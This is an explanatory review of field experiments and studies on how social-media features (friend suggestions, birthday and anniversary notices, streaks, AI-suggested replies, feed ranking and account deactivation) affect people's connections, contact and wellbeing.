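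When Cal looked at his new follower's profile, X showed him that Bea also followed the account. For a randomly chosen group of people in Cal's position, the researchers removed this cue by briefly blocking and unblocking Bea beforehand, which broke the link between her and their account. In another comparison, they followed people from an account that had never had a link to Bea.

The mutual connection raised the rate of following back by 35%. If 10 in 100 people would have followed back without it, 13 or 14 would do so with it. Mosleh and colleagues found a larger effect among people who had interacted more with the mutual follower. Sociologists would expect this, since people are usually more interested in a close friend's acquaintances than in a stranger's.

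Observational studies imply a much stronger effect, partly because they cannot fully separate the effect of a mutual friend from the circumstances that come with having one. In *The invisible handshake* (2025), a summary of the work for general readers, Eckles gives the example of someone who befriends Alice, a friend of his friend Bob. He might do so because he wants to know Bob's friends, because he keeps meeting her at Bob's barbecues, or because all three share a hobby. The experiment excluded the last two explanations, as well as any help from Bob, such as an introduction. The 35% is therefore the effect of one line of text on a profile, and a real mutual friend could easily matter more.

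Support for the same political party can be a stronger cue. In an earlier Twitter experiment with 842 users, people were about three times as likely to follow back an account that supported their own political party as one that supported the other. A platform that displays shared friends and opinions next to each suggestion could therefore affect which suggestions people accept, even if it never changed whom it suggested.

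Both experiments relied on fake users, which is a drawback for a study of relationships because anyone who followed one back was not connecting with a real person. *Independently testing prosocial interventions*, a set of recommendations from 31 researchers, says that such accounts reveal how real people behave on a real platform, but that passing bots off as people raises ethical problems.

### Things in common

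Another team worked with an online social network to test a similar cue among real users. When someone opened the profile of a person they were not yet friends with, the site randomly varied how prominently it showed what the two had in common, such as a hometown, workplace or interest. The researchers concluded that displaying these similarities can encourage people to become friends. They think this happens because people often don't know what they share with a stranger, and the display gives them information that may be hard to get in offline conversation.

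The viewers had already chosen to open the profile, so the experiment is evidence about how people decide on someone they have come across. It does not show whether the same display would make them look for new people.

### Varied suggestions for new Twitter users

New users of a platform are more likely to stay if the people they follow come from several separate circles, such as family, college and work. One theory is that the variety makes the site more useful. *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (Su, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) tested this theory on people who joined Twitter in 2016.

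The experiment measured the similarity of two accounts by dividing the number of followers they shared by the square root of the product of their follower counts. Two accounts with 100 and 400 followers, 20 of them shared, have a similarity of 20/√(100 × 400), or 0.1. The system sorted each newcomer's possible suggestions into clusters of similar accounts. One group of newcomers saw 20 suggestions from a single cluster, a second saw ten from each of two clusters, and a third saw six or seven from each of three. A control group saw Twitter's usual list.

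Only about 500,000 of the 4.2 million newcomers in the sample had enough varied suggestions to take part. About 2% of these followed exactly the 20 accounts at the top of their list, many by pressing a "follow all" button. The main analysis covers this 2%, roughly 2,500 people in each group. The accounts followed by the single-cluster group were on average 64% more similar to each other than those followed by the three-cluster group, and this difference lasted.

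But about the same share of each group was still visiting Twitter three months later. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4% lower retention in the single-cluster group to 7% higher, relative to the average for these users, so a small benefit from variety is still possible but a large one is unlikely. The groups also posted and liked about the same amount. People who build varied networks are probably also more likely to stay on Twitter.

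People who press "follow all" may not care much whom they follow, so they may be a poor group for detecting a benefit from better choices. Among more selective users, who followed 30 accounts, the variety of their networks barely differed between groups, because they had mixed Twitter's suggestions with their own choices. The suggestions had a lasting effect on the networks of people who accepted all of them, and much less effect on the networks of people who also chose accounts themselves.

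All the groups in this experiment received suggestions, so it could not test whether suggestions in general keep people on a site. *Beyond Personalization* (2019), a review of research on recommenders, reports that suggesting people to new users of social networks inside companies raised both engagement and retention. A newcomer with nobody to follow has little reason to come back, and it may not matter very much which 20 people the site suggests.

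### Friend suggestions on Kwai

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *People You May Know*, ran a large randomised experiment on Kwai, a short-video app, to measure how friend suggestions affect users' networks and activity. The suggestions gave people larger networks, with more mutual links and more links among their contacts. The networks also became more diverse. A network can become both denser and more diverse, for example, if someone adds several classmates who know each other and several colleagues who know each other. These effects grew over time.

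People also posted, watched and interacted with others more. The suggestions worked best on younger users, men, people in cities, and people who had only begun to build a network. The stronger effect on this last group fits the workplace findings, and it means a platform may influence someone's network most in their first weeks there.

The rise in interaction is the closest these experiments come to measuring contact, but on a video app, interaction can mean liking a stranger's clip. To find out whether friendships benefited, the researchers would need to separate messages between people who knew each other from comments on popular videos.

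### Advertisements that asked people to follow a health account

Some prompts to follow an account have almost no effect. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (Kurek, Budak and colleagues, 2025) tested advertisements on X that asked people to follow a reliable source of health information. The advertisements targeted followers of five prominent accounts that had spread false health claims. People rarely unfollow such accounts, so the researchers hoped to add reliable information to their feeds instead.

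The researchers tested four advertisements in February 2025. Two promoted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, and two promoted Those Nerdy Girls, a group of women scientists who explain health research. For each account, one advertisement had a neutral message and the other appealed to independence, urging people to "break the bubble and explore something new".

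| Advertisement | Views | Clicks | Click rate | Recorded follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, neutral | 6,806 | 64 | 0.94% | not measured |
| CDC, independence | 7,305 | 114 | 1.56% | not measured |
| Those Nerdy Girls, neutral | 7,075 | 59 | 0.83% | 2 |
| Those Nerdy Girls, independence | 7,396 | 59 | 0.80% | 1 |

The appeal to independence brought the CDC significantly more clicks than any other advertisement. It made no difference for Those Nerdy Girls, who gained three followers from 118 clicks, at about $164 per follower.

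The 28,582 participants the study reports are advertisement views, so one person may be counted more than once. Nobody knows how many people followed the CDC, because X no longer gave researchers affordable access to lists of followers and the agency declined to share its own. At most, it was the 178 people who clicked. If they followed at the same rate as those who clicked through to Those Nerdy Girls, the CDC gained four or five followers.

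Despite these gaps, the result shows that the advertisement is a poor way to change what people read. It persuaded at most about 1% of viewers, and probably far fewer. Studies with results like this one often go unpublished, which can make prompts look more powerful than they are.

Kurek and colleagues also showed the advertisements to 400 people who had doubts about vaccines or mistrusted science, and asked those who would not click on them to explain why. Many said they generally avoid acting on advertisements or did not find these ones compelling. People often disliked the CDC and had never heard of Those Nerdy Girls.

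### Why some prompts work and others don't

The successful prompts mostly suggested things people were already inclined to do. A newcomer to Twitter has just signed up to follow accounts, and the "follow all" button takes one tap. People may also feel it is polite to follow back a stranger who has just followed them. The people who saw the health advertisements, by contrast, had come to X for something else and already followed sources that often disagreed with the CDC.

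The suggested person or account probably matters too. A mutual friend vouches for someone in a way that an advertiser cannot, and a shared hometown gives people something to talk about. Both also suggest that the new contact might be interested in return, whereas an institution such as the CDC will not follow someone back out of courtesy.

The studies compared here differed in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference was decisive. An experiment could show the same health account to similar people as an advertisement, an ordinary suggestion, or a suggestion naming a friend who already follows it. If the suggestion naming a friend did much better, the friend's name would be the likely reason, but if all three failed, the problem would probably be the account itself.

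People are most likely to accept a suggested connection when they already have a lot in common with the other person, but LinkedIn's experiments suggest that such ties are not always the most useful. A platform that selects suggestions by how often people accept them could therefore steer members towards close colleagues when an acquaintance with ten mutual connections would help their careers more.

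### Links, contact and regret

Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on SocialBlue, IBM's internal social network, that compared several ways of suggesting colleagues to connect with. People accepted friend-of-friend suggestions most often, but the resulting links had the least activity. Some of these colleagues may never have spoken, while others may have sat at neighbouring desks and had no reason to use the site.

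*Engineering Social Networks* (2026) used the random assignment of students to groups and classrooms to test the effect of contact itself, and measured their social interactions. Sharing a classroom raised the chance of a tie between two students by 3 percentage points, from a baseline of 8%. This proportional increase is close to the 35% effect of a mutual follower on X, but the students' new ties were with people they could talk to.

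A platform could collect similar evidence about its suggestions. A year after a randomised test, it could ask people in each group how many friends they had seen or phoned in the past month, how close they felt to them, and whether they regretted accepting any of their new connections. It would have to ask about all their friends, including those they made elsewhere, because new contacts may take time away from old ones. LinkedIn's or Kwai's records would show the same growth for two people who each gained 30 connections, even if one now has lunch with one of them and is very glad of the suggestions, while the other has spent the year reading posts from former classmates and seen less of her brother.

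## Reminders to get in touch: message logs and small field trials

Contact prompts act on existing ties, so counting links cannot measure their effect. Researchers have mostly counted messages instead, and a few have asked people how close they feel to the friends who write to them.

### Birthday posts in New Orleans

Many early Facebook users seem to have written to distant friends mainly on their birthdays. Viswanath, Mislove and colleagues (2009), in *On the Evolution of User Interaction in Facebook*, collected the wall posts of about 60,000 people in the New Orleans network. Only 12% of the friendships had produced even one post. Among 59,916 pairs who did write, 48,689 exchanged five posts or fewer in their first year as Facebook friends.

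More than half of such pairs waited over a month after becoming friends before the first post, whereas the researchers had expected them to write a little at the start and then stop. Over 39% of these first posts contained the word "birthday" or "bday", and 54% of the pairs exchanged at least one birthday message. Pairs who wrote more often typically started within six days and did not need an occasion.

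Facebook reminded users of friends' birthdays when they logged in, which may explain the pattern. But people sent birthday greetings long before Facebook existed, and the logs include no similar users who didn't get the reminder. Viswanath and colleagues write in one place that the pattern "could be due to" the reminder, which is as much as their data support, but in another that the reminder "caused much of the activity".

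### Early and late notices on LinkedIn

LinkedIn's work-anniversary notices provide better evidence that reminders cause messages, because LinkedIn cannot send them all at once. Members enter only the month they started a job, and LinkedIn spreads the notices to their connections across that month. Each notice has a "Say congrats" button that fills in a draft message.

In *Estimating Network Effects Using Naturally Occurring Peer Notification Queue Counterfactuals*, Tutterow and Saint-Jacques (2019) compared members whose connections got the notice in the second week of January 2018 with members whose connections got it in the fourth. Over the second and third weeks, members of the early group received an average of 4.4 more messages. Since the week was arbitrary, the notice almost certainly caused the difference.

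The same comparison for birthdays gave 8.9 more messages. This figure probably overstates the reminder's effect. The early group had their birthdays in those weeks, and some friends would have remembered without a reminder, whereas hardly anyone remembers when a former colleague started a job.

Tutterow and Saint-Jacques, who worked at LinkedIn, found that receiving a birthday or work anniversary message made people use the site more. The correlation between messages received and pages viewed exaggerated this effect about eightfold for birthdays and nearly threefold for work anniversaries, mostly because people who get many messages are heavy users anyway. It is unknown whether any of these messages led to a conversation.

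### Eleven false birthdays

In the summer of 2017, a team that included the law professor Brett Frischmann recruited 11 people to change their birthdays on Facebook to randomly chosen dates. Frischmann reports in *How Facebook Programmed Our Relatives* that 10.7% of the volunteers' 10,042 friends wished them a happy birthday on the false date, or about 98 per volunteer. Others sent texts or phoned. Very few people noticed that the date was wrong, and the rate of greetings was statistically indistinguishable from the rate on the volunteers' real birthdays in 2015 and 2016.

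Nobody has another reason to write on a false birthday, so Facebook must have caused nearly all of these greetings. The rate was similar on real birthdays, which suggests that few of the people who write know the date themselves, but a trial with only 11 volunteers could have missed a moderate difference.

Frischmann concludes that Facebook has "programmed" people to respond automatically, but a simpler reading is that they trust a calendar. We wouldn't say a patient was programmed if they relied on an appointment card, which is usually right, and went to the dentist on the wrong day because of a mistake on it. Facebook users supply their own dates, so their friends have good reason to believe them.

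The wording of the greetings is also inconclusive. Frischmann found that 27% of the messages were only "HBD" or "Happy Birthday", with no name. But people have long used stock phrases on birthdays, and a short greeting may be all that a distant cousin expects.

The best evidence for Frischmann's view is the incident that prompted the trial. He had earlier changed his own listed birthday, and a close relative who had phoned him on the real date posted a greeting on the false one. If many friends had congratulated the same person twice within a few months, it would be fair to say that they were responding without thinking, but one relative is not enough to establish this. Frischmann calls the trial's results preliminary. A funder withdrew from further studies after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

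### An excuse to write

A birthday may also give people the excuse they want for getting in touch. In *People are surprisingly hesitant to reach out to old friends*, Aknin and Sandstrom (2024) found that 91% of 441 Canadian students had lost touch with a friend they cared about. Their strongest worry about getting in touch was that the friend might not want to hear from them. They rated the friend's birthday the best of eight possible reasons for writing, at 4.8 out of 7.

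Without such an occasion, most people did not act on a direct prompt. In two experiments, Aknin and Sandstrom asked people to think of an old friend they would be happy to reconnect with and whose contact details they had, then encouraged them to send a message on the spot. In the first experiment, 28% of 453 people sent one, and in the second, 37% of 604 did. Telling them that the friend would appreciate it, or not to overthink it, made no detectable difference.

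Practising writing to friends worked better than persuasion. In a later experiment with 194 people, some spent three minutes writing to current friends while others browsed social media. According to National Geographic, 53% of those who had practised then wrote to an old friend, compared with 31% of those who had browsed.

These results are some evidence against the idea that people obey prompts mechanically. They are not decisive, because the prompts came from a survey, and people may respond with less thought to an app they open every day.

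### Pairs who had stopped writing

In *Reviving dormant ties in an online social network experiment*, Lim, Correa and colleagues (2013) tested whether a platform could restart contact between people who had stopped messaging each other. On a mobile social network they could not name, they looked for pairs of active users who had written to each other every month from January to July 2012 and then exchanged nothing in August. They chose 666 pairs with no members in common, so that one pair's messages would not affect another pair, and randomly divided the pairs into three groups.

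In October, an official account on the network wrote to both members of each pair in two of the three groups. It told one group how many messages the silent friend had recently sent, and the other that mutual friends had been exchanging messages with that friend. Both kinds of message linked to the friend's profile. The third group received no message.

Lim and colleagues counted a tie as revived if the pair exchanged at least one message by the end of October. They left out pairs the messages could not reach and 38 pairs who had already started writing again. For each revived tie, they also divided the number of later messages by the pair's monthly average from May to July.

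| Message | Revived ties | Median contact, 10–31 October | Median contact, November–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's own activity | 66 of 197 (34%) | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Mutual friends' activity | 39 of 190 (21%) | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| None | 40 of 196 (20%) | 0.20 | 0.63 |

The message about the friend's own activity therefore revived about 13 extra ties in every 100. The message about mutual friends had no visible effect. Lim and colleagues suggest that people may see no need to contact someone who is already busy talking to their other friends. News of a friend's own activity may also have made a reply seem more likely.

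October's contact covers only three weeks, so a value of about 0.67 would mean a full return to the old level. The more successful message revived a third of the ties between pairs who were sent it, and by November and December half of those ties had returned to the old level. The paper's abstract emphasises that half, but it is only about one in six of all the pairs who were sent the message. Most pairs had exchanged fewer than ten messages in July, so the old level was often low.

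The figures for later contact are also weaker evidence than the revival rates. They cover only pairs who started writing again, and pairs who resumed because of the message may differ from those who resumed on their own. Lim and colleagues suspect that the message about mutual friends did harm, but their evidence is only about 40 revived ties in each of two groups. They also found that pairs in the same country were easier to revive (34% versus 20%), but the table behind this result lists 213 pairs in the group, while the main comparison of revivals includes only 197.

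"Dormant" is a rather strong word for these ties. A fifth of the pairs who received no message resumed contact within three weeks, so many of the silences were probably temporary. A message that works after a summer without contact might not work for friends who last spoke nine years ago.

### Written messages and one-click responses

More messages do not necessarily make people feel closer. Burke and Kraut's *Growing Closer on Facebook* (2014) combined Facebook's records with monthly surveys of 3,649 users about their relationships with 26,134 friends. Users rated how close they felt to each friend on a seven-point scale and reported how often the two of them talked in person, by phone and online outside Facebook.

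Burke, who worked at Facebook, and Kraut separated composed messages, such as comments, wall posts and private messages, from one-click responses such as likes. They then predicted each month's closeness from the previous month's closeness and the contact in between. In simplified form, their model is

closeness this month = 0.76 × closeness last month + 0.02 × composed messages received + other terms

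Messages are measured here in standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, so a value of 1 means the friend wrote considerably more than average. Composed messages were associated with growing closeness, while one-click responses had no detectable relationship with it. Reading a friend's posts without responding was associated with as large an increase in closeness as receiving messages was.

All these effects are small. A friend who wrote one standard deviation more in one month would seem 0.02 points closer on the seven-point scale. If the friend kept this up and the model continued to hold, the gain would level off at 0.02/(1 − 0.76), or about 0.08 points. Messages on Facebook made no clear difference for family members or for people already in frequent contact elsewhere.

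Burke and Kraut did not randomise who wrote to whom, so people may have written more because they were growing closer for some other reason. Controlling for earlier closeness and other contact reduces this problem, but LinkedIn's eightfold exaggeration shows how large it can be. The sample was also unusual, because participants were on average 13.5 years older than typical users and had themselves named more than half of the friends as people they felt close to.

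The main difficulty in applying the study to birthday reminders is that it did not examine the content of the messages. It counted a "happy birthday" post as composed, although Burke and Kraut suspect that such a post does no more for closeness than a like. The result is therefore encouraging for a friend who writes three sentences about an operation, but it is weak evidence that a two-word greeting prompted by a notification helps.

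One-click responses may still help people start to reconnect. One participant described a sister who had not spoken to them for two years after a falling-out. The sister sent a friend request, liked a few pictures, began to leave short comments, and eventually wrote to arrange a visit.

Discouraging easy responses can also leave people with no response at all. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a two-week Facebook experiment with a new way to reply to Stories, which are short-lived photos and videos. The team expected the design to increase written replies and reduce one-tap reactions. The number of active posters who received any feedback fell by 1.2%, and the number of people posting each day fell by 0.25%. A few more written replies might make up for that loss overall, but they wouldn't help the people who received no feedback.

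### Streaks

Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers, prompts contact by counting streaks, the consecutive days on which two users have sent each other a photo or video. The app shows the count beside a flame, adds an hourglass when the streak is about to end, and resets the count to zero after a missed day.

Mohanlal (2026), in *Research into gamification on Snapchat*, surveyed 300 users aged 13 to 21 for Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. Of these, 86% actively maintained streaks, but 42% would not turn the feature on if they had the choice. At least 28% of the sample therefore maintained a streak but would have preferred not to have the feature. One reason they kept going is that stopping affects someone else. Some users feared that a friend would be angry, and about half of those with streaks would mind if the other person broke one.

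Some of this contact has very little content. Some users told Mohanlal that they photographed the ceiling or covered the camera, and kept streaks with people they would not otherwise message. Others were glad to have a record of a daily habit with their best friends. Bits of Freedom, which campaigns for legal limits on such features, used a non-random sample made up mostly of adults. But not all of its findings were unfavourable to Snapchat, as 63% of respondents thought their social lives would be neither better nor worse without it.

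Teenagers have found ways to tell each other which messages matter. Hristova, Jovicic and colleagues (2022), in *Why did we lose our snapchat streak?*, interviewed 25 Austrian pupils, some of whom wrote "streak" or "mass snap" on pictures so that nobody would mistake them for personal messages. One girl, Viola, sent a "Good Night" picture to a boy, who asked whether it was meant for him. She replied that it was a mass snap, and thought he had asked because he wanted it to be personal.

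In late 2022, 156 students at two American universities answered questions about the person with whom they had their longest streak. Streak length had almost no correlation with how close they felt to that person (0.05), and the share of empty messages had a moderate negative correlation (−0.30). Empty messages may weaken friendships, but it is at least as likely that people send them to friends they have less to say to.

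### Messages that software helps to write

LinkedIn's "Say congrats" button gives users both a reason to write and a message to send. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) tested a similar feature. They had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue and randomly gave some participants suggested replies to choose from. Using these replies made people seem more cooperative and friendly in their partners' eyes, probably because the suggestions tended to be positive.

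But participants who suspected their partners of using suggested replies rated them as less cooperative and friendly, whether or not the suspicion was correct. Their guesses were only weakly related to actual use. The researchers did not randomise suspicion, so some participants may have suspected partners they already disliked. The participants were also strangers with no friendship to maintain.

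The penalty remains even when a clear label means readers don't have to guess whether AI was used. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that people judged the senders of messages labelled as AI-assisted to be less warm. The proposed explanation is that the effort of putting a feeling into words is part of what convinces the reader. On this view, drafting a birthday message automatically saves the sender effort but makes the message less valuable to the recipient.

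People who know each other may see the effort differently. In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), a few participants thought using AI for personal messages was insincere, but most took it as a sign that someone cared about the relationship. One woman was moved almost to tears to learn that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. Her mother had gone to some trouble, though, unlike someone who taps "Say congrats". All the participants had also used AI for such advice themselves, which probably made them more forgiving.

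### Whether prompts replace better contact

Without a reminder, most people would probably not contact a distant friend. Most of the friendships in New Orleans had no wall posts, and few people know the birthdays of former colleagues. A yearly greeting may make it easier to ask such a person for advice later, although no study here tested this. Sending one takes little effort and is unlikely to replace a phone call, because the sender probably wouldn't have called anyway.

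A prompt could do more harm among close friends and family, because someone who has posted a greeting may feel that they have done their duty and not phone. Frischmann's relative posted and phoned, and in Burke and Kraut's data people who wrote to each other more on Facebook also tended to talk more by phone and in person. This is some evidence that online messages don't replace other contact, but close friends would use every channel more anyway.

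If a birthday notice brings in about 100 greetings but leads three close friends to post instead of phoning, Facebook's records will show the greetings but not the missing calls. Facebook could test for this effect by hiding birthday notices from a random sample of users, then asking them and the friends whose birthdays were hidden about calls and visits that week.

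## Randomised experiments on feeds and on leaving a platform

Feed ranking could matter much more to friendships than a birthday notice, which concerns one friend on one day, because it affects which of several hundred people a user hears from every day. Researchers have run large experiments on feeds, mostly to learn whether ranking changes political opinions. The results are still useful here because one experiment recorded which accounts people chose to follow, and others looked at how people spent their time after leaving a platform.

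### The two feeds on X

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. "Following" showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. "For you", the default, reordered these posts, hid some and added others from accounts they did not follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The 4,965 people who finished the study earned $2.50 for using their assigned feed and returning for a final survey. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

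Before the study, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, which let the researchers run two experiments at once, one on turning the algorithm on and one on turning it off. Within each group, they compared people assigned to switch feeds with those who kept their original feed.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.12 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

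| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | 95% interval | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 | +0.01 |
| All political attitudes combined | +0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 | +0.02 |
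| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 | +0.01 |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.32 | −0.01 |

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. Switching it on made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the Trump investigations unacceptable (interval 0.8 to 10.2) and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president (1.8 to 13.0). It had no detectable effect on which party people supported, how they felt about the two parties, or how satisfied they were with life.

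Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, so the true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimates. The combined measure is the most reliable political result because it does not depend on picking one question out of many.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one. Political activists supplied 22% of the posts in the chronological feed and 27% in the algorithmic one, and entertainment accounts supplied 42% and 52%.

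The median post had 40 likes in the chronological feed and 933 in the algorithmic one. Few people have friends whose posts get 933 likes, so the algorithm probably showed users less from ordinary acquaintances. But Gauthier and colleagues sorted accounts into news, activists, entertainment, official and other, with no category for people the user knew.

### Why switching the algorithm off changed so little

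Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises because a feed can change whom people follow, and people rarely undo those changes. Suppose "For you" shows a woman an unfamiliar commentator and she follows him. If she returns to "Following" a month later, his posts will still appear there unless she unfollows him.

To test this explanation, the researchers examined participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study. This feed shows only posts from accounts the user follows, so ranking cannot affect it directly. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who stayed, a difference of 9 percentage points (interval 2.6 to 15.5).

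There is less evidence on whom people follow than on their opinions. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed. Among them, the algorithm raised the share following any conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%, a difference of about ten people.

The study also did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. The evidence that people keep following accounts after the algorithm is switched off comes from participants who had used it before the study began. After seven weeks without it, they followed much the same kinds of account as participants who had kept it.

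Compared with these participants, the ones who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. When Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that unmeasured traits could still explain part of it. For example, someone who chooses a chronological feed may want more control over what they see, and may react differently to posts they did not ask for.

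The same mechanism could easily apply to personal ties. A feed that shows someone a friend of a friend for a few weeks might lead to a tie that lasts for years, even if the platform later changes the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues did not study such ties, though.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

In a similar experiment during the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months, but did not test the reverse switch (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw about 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but also more from politically moderate friends and less abusive language. Their political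 attitudes and knowledge did not detectably change.

Two related experiments also found no effect on attitudes. One removed reshared posts, which greatly reduced how much news people saw from untrustworthy sources (Fortune, 2023). The other cut content from politically like-minded accounts. The researchers said Meta had no control over their findings.

These results may differ from those of the X study because the participants had different starting points. Facebook users in 2020 had used ranked feeds for years, and when the researchers switched the algorithm off, they kept whatever it had led them to follow or join. They resemble the X users who started with the algorithm, and switching it off had no detectable political effect on either group. Nobody has run the opposite experiment on Facebook, which would probably require giving some new users a chronological feed from their first day.

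Differences between the platforms might explain the results just as well. X's algorithm promoted political posts, especially conservative ones, while Facebook's showed users less political content than a chronological feed did. Switching on Facebook's algorithm might therefore have had little political effect even on people who had never used it.

The two studies' results also conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both studies tested for effects on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other, and found none. The effects the X study did find were on policy priorities and views of events in the news, where opinions are probably less settled. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert reactions, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist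 Walter Quattrociocchi called the X findings complementary to those from Meta's platforms.

### Feeds that researchers designed

Even if a chronological feed has no effect on attitudes, another ranking might. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. A browser extension rearranged, removed or added posts for six months around the 2024 American election. Some rankings promoted posts that expressed compassion or curiosity, and another added news from reliable sources.

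On average, the new rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The 2020 experiments could have missed an effect this small, because their margins of error were about 0.03 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, since their extension did not work on phones and could not change what other people posted.

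The rankings reduced Facebook use by 0.37 minutes a day, increased X use by 0.32 minutes a day, and slightly worsened people's reported experiences on the platforms. This decline came mainly from two versions, which added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that posts from unfamiliar accounts may have displaced posts that users valued. If some of the displaced posts were from friends, the loss would be relevant to social ties, but the main results do not report friends' posts separately. The rankings had no detectable effect on wellbeing.

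The polarization index included a question about how comfortable people would be having friends who supported the other party. This is the closest the main results come to measuring friendship, but being comfortable with the idea of such a friend is very different from being in contact with one.

### Paying people to leave

Experiments that pay people to deactivate their accounts provide more evidence about how people spend time with friends. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate for the four weeks before the November 2018 American elections. This freed about an hour a day for the average person. People spent less time online overall, and more time watching television alone and socialising with friends and family. They knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarised and their wellbeing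 improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. They used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

This is fairly good evidence that Facebook was displacing some time with friends and family, though people also spent some of the freed time watching television alone. The results concern friends and family in general, so someone who left Facebook might have seen more of two neighbours but lost touch with a cousin abroad.

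A much larger experiment before the 2020 election found less change in what people did offline. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025) covers more than 35,000 adults. NDTV reports that they had all used the relevant app for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers paid about 27% of them to deactivate for six weeks, while the rest left for only the first week. Everyone had agreed to leave for a while, so willingness to quit alone would not explain a difference between the groups.

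| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Group with the clearest benefit | People over 35 | Women under 25 |
| Where the freed time went | Mostly to other apps | Entirely to other apps |

The emotional measure combined happiness, depression and anxiety. An improvement of 0.060 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram result did not hold under stricter statistical tests, according to NDTV. Business Today (2026) reports a larger improvement of 0.111 for women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram, but the researchers describe their comparisons between groups as exploratory. When researchers divide a sample in many ways, some group will often show a large effect by chance.

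Northeastern Global News reported that people who left Facebook spent only about nine more minutes a day offline. The pandemic may be one reason for the difference from 2018, since many people could not easily visit friends in the autumn of 2020. Other apps had also become better substitutes by then. Someone who leaves Instagram and opens TikTok has not gained time for friends, so a small improvement in mood is not evidence of better friendships.

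Meta's antitrust trial produced similar evidence about other apps. Meta hired an expert who paid people to stop using its products and tracked what they used instead. The court concluded that people who cannot use Facebook and Instagram turn first to TikTok and YouTube (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Key Excerpts*). Because the purpose was to identify Meta's competitors, the ruling covers apps more than visits and phone calls.

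The improvements in wellbeing are also hard to interpret because participants knew they had left. Someone who expects a break from social media to help may report feeling better for that reason alone. Participants also left while nearly all their friends stayed. A teenager who quits alone may miss invitations, but if her whole class quit together, they would presumably make plans some other way.

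Deactivation removes the ranking, the accounts a person follows, the friend suggestions and the birthday notices all at once. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced polarization while changing the order of posts in 2020 did not. It also means that nobody can attribute the extra time with friends to the absence of ranking, because having an extra hour each day might have been enough.

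### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced a change to Facebook's feed ranking, with the stated aim of bringing friends closer together. The feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that connecting with people we care about is good for our wellbeing, while passively reading articles or watching videos may be less so. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

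The company turned this aim into a score. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal documents, that an early version of the formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment. The formula then adjusted these points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

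Under such a score, a quarrel can easily look like a close friendship. Ten angry comments between two cousins about vaccines earn 300 points before any adjustment, while likes from 40 relatives on a photograph of a new baby earn 40.

In the documents, company researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Some European political parties had told Facebook that they were posting more negative messages because these now did better. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in America had been growing long before the company existed.

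The 2020 experiments give this reply some support, since removing reshared posts for three months did not change people's attitudes. But they cannot test the complaint about political parties, because a party decides what to post by looking at its whole audience, and changing the feeds of a small sample of users barely affects that decision. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues more generally that people gradually learn from ranking which messages will spread, and that this changes what there is to see.

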